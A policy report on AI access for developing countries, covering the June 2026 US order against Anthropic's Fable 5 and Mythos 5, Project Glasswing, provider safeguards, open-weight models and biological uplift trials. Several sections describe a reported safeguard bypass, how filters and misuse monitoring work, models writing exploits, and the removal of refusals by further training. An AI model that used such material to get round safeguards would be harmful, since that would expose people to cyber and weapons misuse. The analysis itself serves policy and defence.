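The US government promotes sales of American AI abroad through the American AI Exports Program, which began with an executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. OpenAI is one of the programme's main partners, and the programme backs OpenAI's agreement with Chile. A poor country might get a working system sooner by buying a package than by assembling one itself, but it would depend on American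 suppliers at every level, which would make it harder to replace just one of them.

Restrictions have returned in a narrower form. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is aimed at China, which had been renting access abroad to chips it could not import. It also affects the finances of a data centre in Mumbai or Nairobi, because an owner with idle chips needs outside customers and Chinese AI companies are among the keenest. The owner now has to know who its customers are and may have to turn some away, but the same checks would help it notice a dangerous user of any nationality. Restrictions on the models themselves, like the order that cut off foreign users in June 2026, are separate.

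### The proposed UN fund

An international fund could spread the cost of computing and training more widely than Italy or India can. A UN advisory body recommended one in 2024 to help countries that lack chips, data and skilled people. Member states did not create it, but asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to suggest ways to pay for AI capacity through voluntary contributions. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, he called for a $3 billion fund.

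That amount was a target and had not yet been secured. It is more than twice the IndiaAI budget and less than a third of what Gavi plans to spend over five years. If the fund bought its own chips, it would need American export licences for some destinations and would have to find users for the machines. Giving approved teams vouchers to spend with any provider would avoid most of these problems, and the fund could cancel the vouchers if a team misused its access.

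## The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

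### From a closed programme to a public model

The order followed from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The general-purpose language model, announced on 7 April 2026, turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. Anthropic had not trained it for this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. The model also completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

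Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners, all American, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic named neither group. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join.

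On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The government's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It barred all foreign nationals from both versions, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

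On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

### The arguments over the order

The government cited national security but did not publish its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern either. The company believed officials were reacting to a report of a method, found by researchers at Amazon, for getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

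Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but called it narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. No tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic also objected that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over narrow failures would stop all new releases. It does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear, public procedures.

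Two days after the order, 54 security professionals made a similar case in an open letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) names Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, among the signatories. They acknowledged that Anthropic's models are good at turning flaws into attacks, but argued that other models can also find insecure code and that taking the best tools from defenders while adversaries advance is dangerous. They asked for an open, scientific process for judging such risks. Some signatories work for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as relevant expertise.

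The government could have made a better case for the order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the general public from abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell widely. An official who learns of a gap in those safeguards cannot know at first how large it is, so a short pause may be worth the disruption. But that reasoning supports a pause for all users, because a ban on foreigners alone would have left Fable 5 open to American criminals, and to foreign ones with a stolen American account. The government probably singled out foreigners because it was using export controls, which apply to transfers to foreign nationals.

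The order may also have had a political motive. Yasmine Abdillahi, of the Africa Center at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, notes that Anthropic had recently refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The Defense Department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. No public evidence links that dispute to the order, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the government has kept its reasons secret.

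To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless programming requests. The company made four further commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
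- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lutnick described the bargain in similar terms. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An executive order of 2 June had only asked developers to let agencies test their models voluntarily before release, so "approve" suggests a power that no published rule describes. None of the four commitments gives foreign customers notice before another cut-off.

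### How a provider controls hosted access

A provider can put several controls between a hosted model and its users.

One safeguard is staged release, in which the provider first gives the model to a few organisations, learns what it can do and lets them repair the most serious flaws, then widens access. Providers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers as they pass and block those that look harmful.

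A filter can use only the text of a request, so it will misclassify some requests. Anthropic therefore sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An invented example shows how a larger margin blocks more harmless requests. Suppose that 1,000 of every million programming requests are harmful. With a small margin, the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. With a large margin, it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

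| Out of a million requests | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 900 | 990 |
| Harmful, missed | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless, blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |

The larger margin blocks 90 more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones, or 444 harmless requests for each harmful one. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer.

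Providers also look for misuse after the fact, because a request that seems innocent on its own may look suspicious alongside a week of requests from the same account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, which it admits hurts its relations with customers. A health ministry might be unable to accept that condition if its country's law forbids sending patient records abroad.

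The last control is to supply different versions to different people. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of people who want to do high-risk security work and then relaxes some limits for them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that the programme has grown to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. It contrasts this with a closed circle such as Glasswing, and warns that a fully closed model reduces misuse but makes defence depend on one company's private choices. An independent researcher in Accra might pass an identity check, but cannot apply to join a list that the company draws up itself.

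### Why nationality was hard to check

A provider cannot determine a user's nationality from any of these controls. An online service typically has a user's email address, payment card details and the rough location of the connection. Millions of foreigners live in the United States, many Americans live abroad, and anyone can use a VPN to appear to be in another country. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

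Many requests also reach a model without anyone logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into sales software, programming tools and automated agents, which call the model through its programming interface. The model's provider sees the customer's account, not the employee who triggered the request. To obey a nationality rule, each customer would have to sort its staff and trace every program that might pass on their work. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company might not know it was using Fable 5.

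Rules based on a company's home country or owners are much easier to apply. Anthropic already refuses customers from China and Russia, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies whose majority owners are based in such places, wherever the companies operate. A provider can check this once, when the customer signs up. Rules would be similarly easy to apply to a partnership that supplied a few hundred known ministries and hospitals, because a government could exempt them by name. The partnership would not need to ask nurses and patients for identity documents, which many people in poor countries lack.

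### Who finds the flaw first

A security flaw in a program is harmless until somebody finds it. If the program's maker finds it first, it can send users a repair, usually called a patch. An attacker who finds it first can exploit it before any patch exists, and a flaw attacked in this way is called a zero-day. A model that finds flaws quickly and cheaply therefore helps whichever side uses it first.

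Attackers are already using such models. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's programming tool against about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

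This is the argument for giving a model like Mythos to defenders first, but it can also be used against limiting access to a small group. Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards. Defenders left out of Glasswing would then face attackers with the same abilities, without having had a head start. Gorsky finds no African government, network operator or university among the programme's published members. The names of some 190 participants are secret, so some may be African, but outsiders cannot check.

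Fixing software flaws in rich countries can even leave people elsewhere worse off for a time. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and attacks on a flaw can increase enormously after its disclosure. Anyone who has not installed the patch is in more danger than before. In 2017 a malicious program spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited. Organisations with old machines, slow connections and few technicians are the most likely to install patches late.

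### How many flaws were fixed?

Mosk has the best evidence so far on what Glasswing achieved. Chinese technology firms could not get Mythos, so they serve as a comparison group for the American firms that could. Every publicly disclosed software flaw gets an entry in a common international system, which makes it possible to count the flaws each firm found.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and disclosed about two and a half times as many serious ones. They patched reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

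The last result is weaker than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose a firm disclosed 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 14, then it disclosed 2,800 and attackers again exploited 14. The share exploited would fall from 1.4% to 0.5% even if defenders prevented no attacks. Mosk reads the pattern as a sign that defenders found flaws before attackers did, but it would look the same, at least in the short run, if attackers would never have found most of the additional flaws. The study is stronger evidence that publishing so many flaws did not help attackers, which was a serious worry.

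Firms also tend to wait until they have a patch before disclosing a flaw, so public records can miss a backlog of unpatched flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and most were still undisclosed when it ended. Mosk could count only disclosed flaws, so the study cannot show what share of all the flaws Mythos found has been fixed. It also cannot show whether users installed the patches.

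Large firms employ teams to check reports and write patches, while volunteers maintain much open-source software in their spare time. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos in the programme and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits mostly pay for finding flaws, which had become easier than checking and fixing them.

How much a poorer country gains depends on whose software it runs.

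| Software | Could its makers use Mythos in spring 2026? | What can still prevent a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, iPhones, Android, Cisco equipment | Yes | Users have to install the patch, and makers stop updating old devices |
| Open-source programs | A few makers directly, others through partners' reports | Volunteers have to check each report and write the patch |
| Huawei and ZTE network equipment | No | The makers have to search with weaker models |
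| A ministry's own tax or health records system | Not as far as anyone has announced | Perhaps nobody is looking |

Countries outside Glasswing benefit from it because Microsoft sends the same patches to users in Lagos and London. But by Gorsky's figures, Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, and Anthropic's customer rules bar Huawei from using the best tool for checking its equipment. African governments chose Huawei when it offered good prices and financing, long before such a tool existed.

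Outside researchers, whom large firms pay for each flaw they report, may fill some of the gap. Mosk found that after the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They had moved to code that the model had not searched. But they need someone to pay them, and few health ministries offer rewards for finding flaws in their records systems.

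The evidence supports part of the case against withholding. Early access helped those who had it, with no sign of extra attacks, and the programme did not cover much of the software that poor countries rely on. But this does not show that their governments should have received Mythos itself. Each new recipient is another place from which someone could steal access, and a government with no staff available to repair flaws would gain little from finding more.

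### Access without staff

Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, links the question of who can use models like Mythos to institutional capacity. For cyber defence, much of that capacity consists of people who can confirm that a reported flaw is real, patch it without breaking the system and persuade every office to install the new version.

Such people are scarce. Gorsky cites 2023 counts of 8,352 security professionals in Nigeria, 57,269 in South Africa and 482,985 in the United States. That is about one per 27,000 people in Nigeria and one per 700 in the United States. A model that does the work of a whole team should be most valuable where teams are smallest, but someone still has to supervise it.

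Buying equipment to gain independence will not necessarily help. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026) draws on research in Kenya to argue that pursuing digital sovereignty can sometimes increase dependence. For example, a government might build a national data centre that only the foreign company that installed it knows how to maintain.

A partnership could share software patches instead of the model. A trusted team with access to Mythos would search a ministry's software for flaws, write and test the patches, and stay until local staff had installed them. The ministry would need to trust the team with its code, and would probably want a neutral body to employ the team. But the ministry would not receive a powerful model, and this is close to the protective work Ho and colleagues imagined for the Frontier AI Collaborative. Sharing patches would also avoid the weakness of Gorsky's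 plan, which relies partly on negotiating with AI companies for access. Gorsky thinks African countries should negotiate while joining existing schemes for sharing threat information and adopting European safety rules, because training people and building data centres would take years.

### The trusted partners scheme

Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomats as saying that delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use leading American models despite the ban. Most of the discussions were with Lutnick, around the opening dinner, and the partners could have been countries or companies. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* gives the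 aim as stronger cyber defences for G7 countries against rivals such as China, which is different from spreading the benefits of AI to poor countries.

The American position was unclear even then. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from a partisan American outlet relaying another report, described a refusal to give the allies access the same day the talks became public. On 17 June the leaders promised in a joint statement to cooperate more closely on AI's risks and opportunities, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The statement was not binding, because the G7 has no formal powers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Europe and the United States both have an interest in safe access to the best models because they use each other's technology and their financial systems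 are linked.

The scheme lost its immediate purpose when the United States lifted the controls two weeks later. No government appears to have since published a list of partners or rules for joining. Decisions about who is trusted are still made case by case. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

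Even Britain could not count on early access, though its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos in April. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A developing country would be unwise to plan its defences around a place on such a list if one of America's closest allies can lose and regain access within weeks.

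### Which developing countries would qualify?

No rules have been published, so one can only guess, but the United States would probably want a friendly government, institutions able to keep the model secure, and some benefit to American security or business.

India might pass, since its engineers maintain software for companies worldwide and it is one of Anthropic's largest markets. Kenya might too, since it belongs with Britain, Japan and the European Union to a network of governments that share information about AI risks. But both countries want to remain free to deal with China, and American officials might object to Chinese equipment in Kenya's networks. The poorest countries would fail almost any test of security staff and institutions, the areas where they would most need help.

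Admitting companies as partners could extend access to countries whose governments could not qualify, although it would do nothing for those governments' own systems. A mobile-money operator in Kenya or Ghana has a security team and a clear need for access, since criminals already use AI to forge identities and defeat its customer checks. Gorsky puts the value of transactions through African mobile-money systems at about $1.4 trillion a year.

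The cutoff matters little for most of the uses that an AI partnership would fund. The clinics in Nairobi ran their assistant on GPT-4o, a far weaker model than those the order covered. A clinic or school that used one of Anthropic's older models would have noticed no change in June. Abdillahi also observes that few institutions anywhere depended on a model that was three days old. The danger is that a later order could cover models already built into public services, since the government needed only a letter to cut off access this time.

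### Acting together

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), which the British research institute Chatham House published nine days before the order, describes two courses for middle powers. A country can align itself with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or it can coordinate with other middle powers. Chatham House accepts that alignment has advantages, because the next big advance will probably come from one of those two countries, but warns that it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The June order confirmed this by cutting off America's allies along with everyone else. The contract that Leicht recommends, which guarantees a country access to any model on sale in the United States, would bind the company but not the US government.

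Chatham House therefore prefers coordination. It proposes that the network that includes Kenya share information about threats and send teams across borders in an emergency. Governments would form groups with companies, as the security industry already does, and bargain with AI developers as a bloc. They would have leverage because the developers also want customers' trust and a stable system to sell into. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for use in a crisis.

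This could work for warnings and emergency help, which cost little and benefit everyone, but it is less promising as a way to obtain models. The companies may well want to sell to the bloc, but in June Washington made the decision, and middle powers have less to offer Washington than they have to offer Anthropic. Most underserved societies are not middle powers, so the bloc could win access for its own members and still leave most of these societies without it.

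Abdillahi finds a precedent in the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad. Those controls collapsed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European governments jointly pressed for change, and businesses wanted the sales. The European Union obtained better terms for its own members first, and African countries benefited later without having a say.

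Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc this time, through the African Union or regional bodies. Requiring AI companies to run their models in local data centres would not protect African countries, because American export law applies to the company and its technology wherever the machines are. Switching to Chinese suppliers would replace one foreign dependence with another, and building African models could take five to ten years. Agreeing on a common position would be quicker, though the African Union is slow and its members currently make separate deals with the US government and the companies. A modest demand would have a better chance than a claim to the most dangerous models. For instance, African governments could ask that any future order give hospitals, banks and other essential services several months to switch to another model.

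## Open-weight models and China's offer to developing countries

A ministry that has its own copy of an AI model doesn't need advance notice from a supplier that might cut off access. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, users don't need a partnership to buy it, choose the recipients or clear the deal with the supplier's government. Instead of downloading these models, many users buy access from companies that host them.

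### Why poorer countries want open models

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a widely used performance index and cost 60% as much. Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open model, so sellers compete on price, while the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it.

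A user who runs an open-weight model locally keeps the data and can change the model. Local models can also work without a signal, where hosted models cannot. Mozilla describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

A local copy also keeps working during a political quarrel because it doesn't depend on one company's servers. The American order of June 2026 would have had no effect on a model already running in Nairobi or Dhaka. But the copy doesn't improve, so a country that builds on open models still depends on some developer's willingness to release the next one, which may not last. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for years, then offered Muse Spark only through its own programming interface in April 2026, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.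 Mozilla reports that by September a major American developer had returned to open weights, and Washington had debated a ban on them and decided against it.

### Who uses them

In February 2026 Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT, which it made by training Llama 3.1 further on text from across Latin America. Singapore's national AI programme has done similar work for Southeast Asian languages such as Burmese, Thai and Indonesian. It built earlier versions of its SEA-LION model on American open models, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither project had to pay for the expensive initial training of the models it built on.

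Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Most of these users probably use DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on its own computers. They get the low price without local control, and DeepSeek could cut them off as easily as any other host could.

Nobody knows how many clinics, schools or offices run their own copies of open-weight models. A developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a million people or none. The developer also has no record of how each copy is used, which protects a hospital's privacy but makes it hard to measure the benefit of a release or notice misuse.

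### China's offer

China presents its open models as a public good. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), Chinese officials argued at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026 that low-cost open models could narrow global inequality, while American officials warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs.

China proposed the organisation in that title, WAICO, in July 2025. On 17 June 2026, as the G7 summit was ending, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said his government was speeding up WAICO's creation and invited every country to join (Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026)). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a month later, including ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first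 global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories.

Eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In early November, China became the first country to ratify it, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO has 38 founding members and is still preparing to become fully operational.

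One aim of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is to increase access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. That makes WAICO the closest equivalent to the Frontier AI Collaborative that governments have founded. But it is an organisation of states, and it does not appear to have published a budget or a list of what members will receive. A country can download Kimi or Qwen without joining, so membership will have to offer something more, such as training, data centres or help with adapting models. China says WAICO will concentrate on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South.

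WAICO's membership is also far less selective than Ho and colleagues wanted for the Collaborative. Its founders include Russia, which is at war with Ukraine, and Sudan, which is in a civil war. Who belongs matters little when anyone can download the models, but it would matter more if WAICO supplied chips, engineers or unpublished models.

China has also begun to restrict some of its AI exports. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce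 ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption gives up little control, because no government can recall a model that people around the world have already copied. But if developers need a licence for new releases, even a simplified one, the Chinese government can hold back a model it considers too valuable or too dangerous to share. Companies may also hold models back without being told to. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, as available only through a programming interface.

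Chinese models also reflect the government's views on subjects such as Taiwan and Tibet, because Chinese rules require developers to respect official values. Experts can train some of these views out of an open model, but students using a hosted version may not notice them.

### Apertus as a public alternative

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture by the AI researcher Lambert, defines a model as open source if the developer also releases the training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild it. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined provided all the information about training data that the formal definition requires.

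The Swiss universities and national supercomputing centre that built Apertus released its weights, training data and training code. The data covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. A ministry can therefore check what text in its own language the model was trained on, and a local university can learn how to build the next model. Apertus has no owner that might later close it to raise profits, but it depends on Swiss public money.

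Apertus performs worse than frontier models. Taylor and Tan, who present it as a good example, accept that the countries behind such projects still have to close this gap, and want them to coordinate energy, computing power, data and skilled people. The gap may not matter for translating a leaflet or sorting tax letters. It also makes Apertus safer to give away, because a model that is mediocre at programming is of little use to a hacker.

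### Safeguards after a download

Anthropic could respond to the June bypass of Fable 5 by adding a new filter for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. The developer also can't monitor requests for misuse, because it doesn't see them.

Refusals still stop some casual misuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. An unaltered copy therefore answers about one harmful request in nine, and a determined user can remove most of the refusals with further training.

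The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that open-weight models bring large benefits to research and business, especially for people with few resources. It also warns that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace, because nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use them without being monitored. The report notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards work best when a model is hosted rather than released for download.

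The evidence of danger is firmer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Releasing an open model may therefore help a rural hospital with its paperwork but also put its computers in more danger if the hospital installs updates late.

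### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

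Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. A model that understands programs well can work out how to break them on its own, as Mythos did, and a developer can't remove ordinary programming without ruining the product.

Filtering seems to work better for biology, where much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but did about as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers then trained them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the filtering held up far better than safeguards added after training.

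This is the most promising method for open-weight models because it leaves nothing for a user to switch off, but it has two limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a request, so a user who finds the right documents can supply what is missing. The models were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a much larger model may be able to infer facts that its developer removed.

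### Trials of biological uplift

The harm a biologically capable model could do depends on whether it helps people who could not otherwise succeed. By early 2025, AI systems were beating specialists on written tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Controlled trials test whether novices gain that knowledge by using the model.

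In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and longer problems to work on at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Novices with access to 2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of four tests, they also beat experts working without AI. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

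Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience over eight weeks, on practical tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use leading models from mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters turned off, completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

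With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI got further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so a very large effect is unlikely, at least for these models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notes. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so some failures were due to the AI rather than to poor lab technique. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That forecast is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of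 the advice, and the clinic studies in Kenya and Nigeria show that better advice need not lead to better results.

A newer Amazon trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with a little scientific education wrote attack plans, with or without a model that had not yet been released. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The trial confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. It measured the quality of the plans but did not test whether the participants could have carried them out.

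These results are compatible because answering questions, writing a plan and working at a bench are different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different studies, and adds that uplift depends on who the user is. The practical work may still stop a lone novice, while an organised group can combine a model's advice with its members' skills and equipment. All the published trials of practical work concern novices, so they are least informative about the users who could do most with the help.

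### Marginal risk and the lag behind closed models

The models in Zhang's study were closed and current in mid-2025. By April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than any of the three named above on Epoch AI's general index. Anyone can now download a model of roughly that ability, so a new model at the same level would add little risk.

The same reasoning applies to Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score, had been free to download for almost four weeks. Withholding Ergo would have denied attackers very little unless Ergo is better at some dangerous task, such as the hacking that Moonshot tried to suppress, and overall scores can't show whether it is.

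Reflection AI tested marginal risk directly before it released Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a trial with 20 novices compared Beam with Kimi K3, an older open model, and the median score was zero with both. A test that hard provides little evidence about which model would be more useful to somebody with more skill.

Marginal risk also has a flaw as a rule for a whole industry. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the last one did, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk. But after five such releases the risk is 61% higher, so somebody has to track the total as well as the increase from each release.

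How long a closed developer can delay the spread of an ability depends on how quickly open models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score and finds the date when a closed model on public sale first reached it. *How far behind are open models?* instead uses 17 tests, eight of them private, so developers cannot see the questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures only cybersecurity.

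| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability, on average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
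| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

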